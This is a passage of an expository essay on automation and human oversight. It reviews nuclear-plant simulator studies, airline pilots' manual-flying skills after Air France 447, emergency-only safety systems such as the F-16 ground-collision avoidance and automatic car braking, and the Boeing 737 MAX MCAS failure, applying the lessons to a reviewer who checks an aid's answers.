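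Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but they spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. A log of which readings they opened would have made these 11 look careful. A company that logs which documents its reviewers open could be misled in the same way.

### Licensed crews in a full-scope simulator

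Most of the 18 experiments used students on tasks they could learn in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear plants, doubted that the results applied to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they singled out the four experiments whose participants were not students. Routine performance improved with more automation in one, worsened in another and was unrelated to it in the other two. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. But only one of the four experiments had measured a return to manual work, so they had hardly tested what happens after a breakdown.

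In their own test, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed a 2002 experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. Eight crews of licensed operators each worked with four versions of a procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of a task. One version was manual, and the other three automated progressively more of the work.

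Each crew began with a routine test of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor, which took about half an hour. One valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew had to close a separate block valve to stop the leak. A further disturbance, such as an electrical failure or a leak elsewhere, then brought the relief valves back into use. Later the reactor shut down automatically and the relief valves opened again. Unless the crew closed the block valve quickly each time, the reactor would lose coolant and cool too fast. Each crew went through four variants of this scenario, with a different valve sticking in each.

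The researchers measured how quickly the crews responded, how well they handled the task and how heavy they found the workload. The degree of automation had no significant effect on any of these. To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked operators after each scenario how important various plant readings had been, and compared their answers with those of experts. Agreement with the experts rose with the degree of automation, the reverse of the lumberjack prediction. The effect was large, accounting for 30% of the variation by the researchers' measure.

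The operators' own opinions were less favourable. As automation increased, they rated their cooperation with the system lower and reported more difficulty keeping up with what it was doing.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report two other simulator studies with similar results. In an experiment at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after a failure, on situation awareness or on workload. This is weak evidence about professional crews, because most participants were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of events, and examined 17 probable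 cases in detail. They concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the 2019 paper was no proper test of the lumberjack effect, and raised five objections.

They objected that the valve had failed, not the procedure system. The lumberjack effect concerns operators whose aid fails, and an aid that keeps working might well help them deal with a broken valve. This objection is only partly right, because the procedure system stopped when it reached the stuck valve, and the crew had to go on without it. But the stop gave the crew a sign that something was wrong, and the system did not report the open valve as closed. The experiment therefore shows little about an aid that gives wrong information, which is the failure that matters most for the reviewer.

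Skraaning and Jamieson later took up this dispute in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly. They have a point about the narrow definitions, because it makes little difference to an operator who suddenly has to do the work whether the fault lies in the aid or in the equipment it depends on.

The objection to the measure of situation awareness is stronger. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crew also answered the questionnaire after the scenario, when they had had time to work out what had happened. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of situation awareness. That is a fair criticism of the meta-analysis, but it doesn't make the questionnaire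 a better measure of what operators knew at the time.

Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They reported a statistical power of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This largely answers the objection for large effects, but the analysis could still have missed smaller ones, and even a small delay can matter in a reactor.

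Wickens and colleagues were right that the lack of any measure of routine performance is a gap, because the proposed trade-off is between routine performance and performance after a failure. But the experiment could still test whether more automation leads to worse performance after a failure, and the crews' results did not support that prediction.

The last objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' complaints. Those complaints fit the lumberjack effect, but they might also reflect unfamiliarity with a new system. They are a reason to look for a problem with the more automated versions, but they don't prove there is one.

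Another weakness is that a relief valve stuck open in all four scenarios. Wickens expects people to respond worst to the first failure, when it surprises them, and by the second scenario these crews had reason to expect trouble with the valves. Crews continued to differ in whether and when they found the solution, so the task did not become trivial. But averaging four similar failures could hide a drop in performance that occurred only in the first.

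Jamieson and Skraaning went too far in claiming that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". Their experiment shows that licensed crews can cope with a stuck valve about equally well at several degrees of automation, but not how they would cope with an aid that misled them. Wickens and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in their own evidence, calling the lumberjack effect's relevance to real work an open question.

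### From laboratory tasks to professional overseers

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended how to keep aircraft apart, and its advice was always right until it directed one aircraft into the path of another. While the aid was right, participants resolved more conflicts than they did by hand. When it first failed, their performance dropped sharply, but the drop was much smaller for the half who also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, which let them check the advice.

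This is good evidence that experienced people can be caught out when an aid that has always been right fails. It is not a full test of the lumberjack effect, because the experiment did not include the failure of a less automated aid for comparison. Wickens also describes an experiment that made this comparison, but its participants were not professional operators. They steered a simulated robot arm by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The autopilot gave the best results until someone entered the wrong coordinates, and then it gave the worst. The guidance line gave some of the benefit and did little harm. As in the life-support experiment, the aid that harmed performance when it failed was the one that carried out the action.

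In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) examined how automation affects workload and trust. Both could influence how closely operators watch an aid, but neither is a measure of how well operators recover when the aid fails.

The results are also hard to apply to real workplaces for a more basic reason. In the laboratory, researchers can vary one aid and leave everything else alone, but a nuclear plant has many automatic devices that regulate equipment, block dangerous actions or run sequences of steps, and they operate in different combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic plant scenarios from a 1998 experiment by degree of automation, using records of how many devices had been active and for how long. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any order. In their earlier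 critique, the two researchers note that some airlines had a similar experience. The airlines introduced fixed levels of automation for their pilots, found that the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features could not be ranked on a single scale, and went back to letting pilots choose a suitable combination.

This is less of a problem for the reviewer, whose aid does one job. The company can compare versions of the aid that show evidence, recommend a verdict, or approve answers by themselves. But it can't assume that her experience will protect her, or that her losses will be the same size as those measured in students.

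The company could find out by planting errors that the aid wrongly marks as sound. It would need several reviewers for each version of the aid, and should count the first planted error separately because reviewers will be more alert after it. It should also switch the aid off without notice for part of a day, since working without the aid is a different task from noticing its mistakes. In the Berlin experiment, students whose aid only diagnosed faults were better at controlling the system by hand at the end than at the beginning, but six of the 14 had followed the aid's one wrong diagnosis.

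## Airline pilots and the skill of flying by hand

Airliners follow the person-in-reserve rule. The autopilot flies the routine hours, and the crew take over when it disconnects. On a long-haul flight, the autopilot does nearly all the flying between take-off and landing, so the crew get little practice at flying by hand, which they may suddenly have to do. In the six months before his last flight, the copilot at the controls of Air France flight 447 had logged 368 flying hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings.

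### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit of the Airbus A330. France's accident investigators, the BEA, describe what happened next in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). They worked it out from the flight recorders, which searchers found on the seabed almost two years after the crash.

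Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

The copilots now had to fly by hand near the upper limit of the aircraft's capability, in turbulence, with false speeds on their displays. Several onboard systems had detected the cause, but the messages on the central display listed only its consequences. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could have led the copilots to think the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

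The aircraft rolled to the right. The pilot flying moved his stick almost from one limit to the other to level the wings, and also pulled it back. The nose rose and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. Both men said they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the written procedure for unreliable airspeed. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb, and the other copilot went back to working out what had failed.

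The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled back on the stick. Neither man mentioned the warning. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the measured airspeed was so low that the computers rejected the readings the stall warning relied on, and the warning stopped. Later, when the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

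### Poor handling and confusion

The first mistake was in how the pilot handled the aircraft. The BEA called his early stick movements abrupt and excessive, and attributed them to shock, an unfamiliar control mode and a lack of practical training at high altitude. It could not explain why he kept pulling the stick back. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or carrying out a climb he had wanted to make before the failure.

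The later mistakes seem to have come more from confusion. The pilot flying said he had the impression they were going fast, and he reduced thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, had come back on and at times indicated that the nose should go up. The captain had not seen the climb, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything.

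Training also contributed to the confusion. All three pilots had practised losing their airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous few months, but that exercise did not include the stream of failure messages they faced over the Atlantic. The BEA thought this difference might explain why the copilots did not connect the lost readings with the procedure for that failure.

The copilots had never trained in hand flying at high altitude, so they could not have lost that skill, and the accident is not a clear case of deskilling. They are closer to the next generation of operators that Bainbridge worried about, who never learn to do what the automation now does. Their more basic flying skills may also have faded, but the accident can't show this because nobody had measured how well they flew by hand before it.

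Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. The BEA studied the events and found that these crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, and that almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Confusion was therefore normal, and flight 447 differed from the other flights in its steep climb. The other crews had stayed close enough to their flight path to survive without a correct diagnosis.

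This suggests that an overseer who takes over from an aid needs a safe first action that doesn't depend on understanding the fault. For a pilot, that means holding a suitable pitch and thrust. The false readings on flight 447 lasted about a minute at most, so a crew that kept the aircraft roughly level would probably have got correct speed readings back. The company's reviewer has an easier option, since she can hold back a doubtful answer while she investigates.

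The accident also exposes a weakness in handing people the cases an aid can't handle. The autopilot disconnected because its speed data had failed, and the pilots needed the same data to fly by hand. If the company's aid passes an answer to the reviewer because the price list is corrupted, checking the answer against that list won't help her. The aid should at least show her why it passed the answer on.

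### Sixteen pilots without their usual automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator to find out which skills pilots keep after years of automated flying. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each flew with a second pilot who, as part of the experiment, carried out instructions but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

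The researchers first tested hand-eye skills, meaning reading the instruments and moving the controls. The pilots followed a route stored in the flight management computer, which also tracked their position. They flew part of it on autopilot, part by hand with the flight director, and part by hand without it. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two did so with the flight director off as well.

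Most of the pilots still flew well. During the arrival, they went off course on only one of 48 occasions when flying without either aid. They missed assigned speeds more often by hand than on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. The exception was the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. In that phase, they strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions in one hand-flown condition and on two of 32 in the other. The paper's table attributes the worse result to flying without the flight director, but its text attributes it to flying with one, so it is unclear from this result whether the flight director helped.

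The pilots had much more trouble when they had to do the thinking as well. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons and charts, which none of them had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Most could still work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

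The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have warned of them.

| Number of pilots, out of 16 | Altimeter lagged | Heading was wrong | All airspeeds were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a problem | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
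| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

The pilots rarely had trouble noticing that something was wrong. When the altimeter or heading was false, a correct reading was available elsewhere in the cockpit, but about a third of the pilots did not look for it. No correct airspeed reading was available, and all but one pilot followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, as the copilot on flight 447 should have done, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning between four and 13 times.

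The pattern agrees with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe. After four months without flying, newly trained pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills but had lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of a flight. That experiment is better evidence of forgetting, because the researchers knew how well the pilots had flown before the break. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their 16 pilots, some of whom may never have been good at diagnosing faults. A copilot who spoke up would also have caught some of these pilots' errors.

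Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills by following closely what the automation does, and lose them if they let their attention drift. If so, an overseer could stay in practice by working through routine cases alongside the aid. But the researchers measured attention and errors in the same simulator session, so the result may only mean that distractible people do worse when the work gets hard. They also doubted that pilots can be taught to pay much closer attention to a system that hardly ever fails.

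### Recent practice and total experience

Hand-eye skills may be less secure than they appeared in those 16 pilots. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence. Ebbatson's doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), examined whether practice makes a difference and was the basis for a 2010 paper with Harris and colleagues.

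Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline straight after their annual licence check. They flew a simulator approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Low cloud then forced them to abandon the landing. An examiner judged that 78% handled the aircraft well and that the other 22% were safe but noticeably weaker, although they had all passed the check.

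Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily on this approach (the correlation between practice and variation in speed was −0.44). Total flying hours made no significant difference. Hours spent in less automated aircraft earlier in their careers affected how pilots moved the controls, but not how accurately they flew.

The thesis is weaker evidence that recent practice improves performance than it first appears. Ebbatson compared practice with more than 70 measures of performance and found 12 significant links, where chance alone would produce about four. The p-values imply that he tested recent practice for an effect in one direction only, but long-term experience for an effect in either. If recent practice is also tested in both directions, only five of the 12 links remain significant. One is the link with steady speed, which matters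 because poor speed control has contributed to many accidents. But pilots largely choose when to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may do so more often.

Comparing long-haul and short-haul pilots partly avoids this problem, because the type of route limits how often a pilot can practise. *Flying the Needles* reports that long-haul pilots flew instrument approaches less accurately by hand, and that recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the result supports Ebbatson's. According to the BEA, an internal safety review at Air France had also found that the airline's long-haul pilots sometimes flew poorly.

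For the reviewer, this means that ten years in the job would be no guarantee that she could still check answers without the aid.

### Hand flying on ordinary flights

The simplest remedy is for pilots to occasionally switch off the automation on normal flights. Regulators in the United States and Europe both support this, though not equally strongly.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for hand flying on passenger flights, and says that every pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft manually. This advice is not binding, but the agency's regulations do require airlines to train their pilots in manual flying.

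*Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union's regulator, EASA, also encourages but does not order airlines to include manual flying in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. But EASA considers the American advice too open to extensive hand flying, and wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first, including the weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience. European airlines' policies range from requiring automation at all times except take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain altitude.

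On ordinary flights, pilots who turn off the autopilot but follow the flight director still rely on a computer to work out where to steer, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps the pilots' instrument reading sharp. Pilots would practise more if they also turned off the flight director, and more again if they worked out their own position before looking at the map. The reviewer can likewise choose how much help to turn off, and she will get little practice from typing her own verdict if the aid has already highlighted the doubtful sentence.

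The other gap is at high altitude, because EASA directs this practice away from airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation, which includes normal cruising levels. Flight 447 was at 35,000 feet when its autopilot disconnected. More hand-flown approaches might have improved its copilots' general flying, but would not have taught them how the aircraft handles in the thin air at that height.

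### Rare failures in the simulator

Pilots therefore have to practise some emergencies in a simulator. The BEA recommended that European regulators require pilots to practise regularly flying by hand near and in a stall, including at high altitude. Air France had already added a simulator session in the summer of 2009. Crews in that session lost their airspeed readings during take-off and cruise, flew at high altitude without the normal protections, approached a stall and landed without airspeed readings.

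The session covers what the copilots had lacked, but pilots who know what is coming can't practise being surprised. The BEA complained that simulator exercises were repetitive and familiar to crews, and asked for training scenarios that include surprise. In the 747 experiment, the seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on any of the three faults than the nine who did not. With so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. But Casner and colleagues plausibly suggest that the practice didn't help because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and pilots don't learn a general way of dealing with unfamiliar ones.

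Better sessions would vary the fault and its timing, and would sometimes include no fault. They would also make pilots practise comparing a suspect reading with another source, a step that many of the 16 left out. Pilots may not need an expensive simulator for this, since Casner and colleagues cite evidence that simulators running on ordinary computers can maintain such thinking skills.

There is little direct evidence that any of these remedies works. The FAA based its guidance on studies of accidents and incidents, which can show that pilots lacked a skill but not that the recommended practice restores it. Ebbatson's thesis and the long-haul comparison make it plausible that frequent hand flying preserves handling skill. Neither tested what happens when an airline changes its policy, and neither looked at how well pilots diagnose faults, where the 747 pilots were weakest.

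### What the safety record leaves out

Automation has made flying safer overall. EASA says it contributes substantially to safety because it carries out routine procedures more precisely and on time, reduces opportunities for error, and frees the crew to monitor the flight. It has also contributed to accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but nobody proposes that airlines return to flying everything by hand. The benefits of any extra hand flying have to be weighed against the errors pilots will make while they practise.

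A good safety record doesn't show that pilots have kept their manual flying skills, because few flights test them. As a hypothetical example, suppose automation cuts crashes in routine flying from 100 to 10 per 100 million flights, but pilots get out of practice and crashes after an unexpected disconnection rise from two to six. Total crashes fall from 102 to 16, even though pilots are now three times as likely to fail when they have to take over.

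The earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings are a real example. Because they landed safely, Airbus, Air France and the authorities considered the risk under control. The BEA concluded that this feedback had hidden that crews were not using the procedure the safety case relied on.

Inspections did not reveal the problem either. French inspectors made about 80 checks a year on Air France's 350,000 flights, and the crews knew what the inspectors expected to see. If a company watches its reviewer work for an hour with the aid running and her manager in the room, it will learn equally little about how she would cope without the aid.

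European airlines differ in their policies on hand flying, so researchers could take pilots with similar routes and experience from airlines that forbid it and airlines that encourage it, and give them the same unannounced faults in a simulator. A stronger test would randomly assign half of one airline's crews to practice regularly without the flight director, then compare the two groups over the long term. Research on adaptive automation also lacks this kind of long-term comparison. The test should include navigation and fault diagnosis as well as a hand-flown approach, since a pilot can do well at one and badly at the others.

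## Safety systems that act only in an emergency

Some safety systems reverse the division of work in an airliner by keeping the machine in reserve. The person does all the ordinary work, and the machine takes control for a few seconds only when a crash is imminent. The person's manual skills don't fade as an airline pilot's can, because the person never stops practising. But the machine has to recognise an emergency and act without asking anyone.

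### Pulling up an F-16 at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Most earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) argues that reducing crashes much further requires a system that also flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

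The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts only in an emergency. Skoog (2009), who managed the project at NASA, describes the steps in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The computer tracks the aircraft's motion and looks up the surrounding terrain in a stored digital map. It reduces the terrain to a side view, keeping only the highest point at each distance. It also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an escape began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull of 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. The computer does not intervene as long as that path clears the ground. At the last moment when escape is still possible, it checks its data for faults and the autopilot flies the manoeuvre.

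The autopilot overrides the pilot only during the escape maneuver, and the pilot then takes back control. A disoriented pilot can also start the recovery manually. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the system.

Skoog lists three design priorities in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because F-16 pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. A system that stepped in early would keep disrupting their missions, giving them good reason to switch it off.

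Waiting also makes the trigger more accurate. A pilot who has seen the ground will nearly always pull up before the last possible moment, so a pilot who hasn't pulled up by then probably doesn't know it is there. The computer can therefore infer that the pilot needs help without the heart rate or brain activity measurements that some triggers in the simulator experiments used. A warning has to come earlier to leave the pilot time to react.

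The engineers measured the safety margin as the number of seconds a recovery could have been delayed without the aircraft hitting the ground. The test plan started with dives that left at least four seconds, then reduced the margin to three, two and finally 1.5. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure.

AFRL credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016), Jackman describes head-up display video of the fourth confirmed save. The pilot had passed out, so no warning could have helped. The individual saves are more convincing than AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, which is a developer's estimate. A diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot will almost certainly crash unless something intervenes.

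The system also makes mistakes. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep counted three unneeded recoveries in 1,000 hours of flying by his squadron. Rising ground beyond the target triggered another recovery during a strafing run (an attack on a ground target with the aircraft's gun). Early users often complained about this, but the pilot says those who strafe at the intended speed and angle don't set the system off.

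At three unneeded recoveries per 1,000 hours, a fleet would have 300 in 100,000 hours, far more than the total number of saves. The true rate in ordinary service may be quite different. But even if most activations were mistakes, the system could be worth having, because an unneeded recovery usually wastes a few seconds and spoils an attack, while a missed recovery destroys the aircraft and kills the pilot.

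### Automatic braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking works on the same principle. The car brakes by itself only if a collision is close and the driver hasn't responded. The best recent figures are in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between car makers and the US road safety regulator. PARTS matched the equipment lists of 98 million cars with police crash reports from 16 states.

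| Crashes in which the car hit the one in front | Estimated reduction with automatic braking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

PARTS didn't know how far each car had travelled, so it used the number of times another car hit it from behind as a measure of its exposure to traffic. Suppose cars without automatic braking hit the car in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it hit the car in front 51 times for every 100. The estimated reduction in crashes into the car in front is then 49%. PARTS also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

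The method could make automatic braking look better than it is. If the system sometimes stops a car for no reason, the driver behind may run into it, which would raise the number of times these cars are hit. PARTS points to comparisons based on actual mileage that support its method, so this bias is probably not large. The method could also make the system look worse than it is, because PARTS knew only whether a car had the system, not whether the driver had left it on.

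Automatic braking reduces rear-end crashes by about half, even though these figures include any crashes that happen because drivers who have it watch the road less closely. Such carelessness is a concern with any safety net.

The benefit depends heavily on the kind of emergency. Systems designed to brake for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes involving them by only 8.5%. When someone steps into the road, the car may have too little distance to stop.

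We can't tell from these figures how much of the benefit comes from braking rather than warning, because every car in the study with automatic braking also had a collision warning. Results for lane systems hint that stepping in helps more than warning alone. Cars that only warned a drifting driver had no significant reduction in crashes where a single car left the road. Cars that also steered back towards the lane had 5.3% fewer of these crashes, and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. Cars that only warn have become less common among newer models, so other differences between the cars may explain part of the difference in crashes.

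### When the car asks the driver to take over

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives and the person may watch a film. When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers. They measure takeover time from the signal to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake by more than 10%.

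*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, reports that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the car. A car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres in that time. Averages for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within a study, most drivers tend to respond fairly quickly while a minority take much longer, so a car that allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little time to respond.

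The time the car allows is called the time budget. Many experiments use seven seconds, and researchers' recommendations range from five to 15. Drivers act sooner when they have less time. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, they took an average of 2.10 seconds to act when they had five seconds and 2.89 when they had seven. But Liang and colleagues report that drivers tend to overreact and drive worse when the budget is tight. Very long budgets add little safety, and drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

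A 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues shows why takeover time alone is a poor guide to how much time drivers need. Drivers given three, seven, 11 or 15 seconds to take over began to act after about two to three and a half seconds on average, yet the researchers recommended the full 15. Drivers can turn the wheel before they understand what is happening around them. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* similarly argues that researchers should also measure how long drivers take to regain stable control.

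Machines are better than people at waiting for a rare event and reacting to it at once, and emergency braking makes use of this. The driver watches the road all along, and if her attention lapses for two seconds when a lorry brakes hard on a motorway, the car only has to brake. A car that drives itself until it can't cope lets her stop paying attention. When the lorry brakes, she has only seconds to look up from her film, find out which lane she is in and what is behind her, and choose between braking and steering.

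Emergency braking is not a substitute for the driver. It handles simple situations that she has missed, whereas a takeover request comes when the car encounters something outside its design. A self-driving car still needs a plan for those situations, and the safer one is to keep control until the driver has actually taken over, and to slow down and stop if she doesn't.

The company's reviewer can usually hold an answer while she checks it, so the takeover studies are relevant to her only when a delay would do harm.

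### When a machine may act without permission

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a person should not always have final authority over an automated system, although many engineers believe otherwise. Their reason is that people sometimes have too little time or have misread the situation. They distinguish failing to take a needed action, such as braking when the car in front brakes hard, from taking a wrong one, such as starting to change lanes in front of a faster car.

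For the missing action, they compare a warning with automatic braking. Let *d* be the chance that the computer detects a real danger, *n* the chance that it correctly detects that the driver isn't braking, and *r* the chance that a warned driver responds in time. If the computer's two judgments fail independently, the chances of preventing the accident are:

Warning: *d* × *n* × *r*

Automatic braking: *d* × *n*

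If *d* is 95%, *n* is 99% and *r* is 80%, a warning prevents about 75% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents about 94%. Braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because it doesn't depend on the driver's response.

If the computer wrongly detects a danger, a warning is annoying, but automatic braking may cause a rear-end crash. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the computer can reduce such mistakes by waiting for more information. Waiting is a bigger problem for warnings than for braking, because it leaves the driver less time to react. Their analysis therefore supports the last-moment design of the F-16 system.

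They don't weigh the accidents prevented against the harm of acting wrongly, but their model can be extended to do so. Let *p* be the share of occasions that are dangerous, *f* the chance that the computer sees danger in a safe one, *H* the harm of an accident, and *C* the extra harm of a needless action compared with a needless warning. If the driver isn't braking in either case, acting is better than warning when:

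*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

Suppose one occasion in 10,000 is dangerous and the computer mistakes one safe occasion in 1,000 for a dangerous one. It will brake needlessly about ten times for every real danger. With the earlier values of *d* and *r*, automatic braking is still better if an accident is more than about 53 times as harmful as needless braking. An accident is plausibly that much worse than a short, gentle stop on an empty road, but this is much less plausible for an emergency stop in heavy traffic.

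A driver's wrong action is harder to deal with than a failure to act. The computer can easily detect whether she is pressing the brake, but it has to infer that she is about to change lanes, for example from her glances in the mirror. It could then warn her, stiffen the steering wheel, or ignore her steering. Ignoring her steering prevents the most accidents when the computer is right. But when it is wrong, this stops her from making a safe lane change, though she could still push through a stiff wheel.

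Inagaki and colleagues tested drivers' reactions in a simulator where the computer never made a mistake. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they didn't fully accept a system that blocked their steering, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Real systems make mistakes, so drivers would have better reason to object. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest a design that lets the person take authority back, as the stiff wheel does.

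The reviewer's most dangerous mistake is approving a bad answer, which is a wrong action. An aid that asks her to confirm the approval and shows her the conflicting line in the price list works like the stiff wheel, while an aid that deletes the answer works like the blocked steering.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was inactive on nearly every flight. It was meant to help pilots flying by hand near a stall. When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that a single sensor was acceptable because the safety analysis had classed an MCAS failure as not hazardous.

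On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. According to the FAA's (2020) summary of its review of the aircraft, the sensor's false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down. The pilots corrected this with a switch that moves the stabiliser, but when they released it, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position, so repeated pushes could move it too far for the pilots to counter with the control column alone. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure.

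In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, the computer classified a safe situation as dangerous. Its action could cause the accident the system was meant to prevent, so *C* in the rule above was about as large as *H*. With the other example numbers unchanged, acting would be better than warning only if the computer made this error on fewer than about one in 50,000 safe occasions. Inagaki and Sheridan's model also treats a false action as a single event, but MCAS acted wrongly repeatedly. The pilots' corrections should have counted as evidence that something was wrong, but they made MCAS ready to act again.

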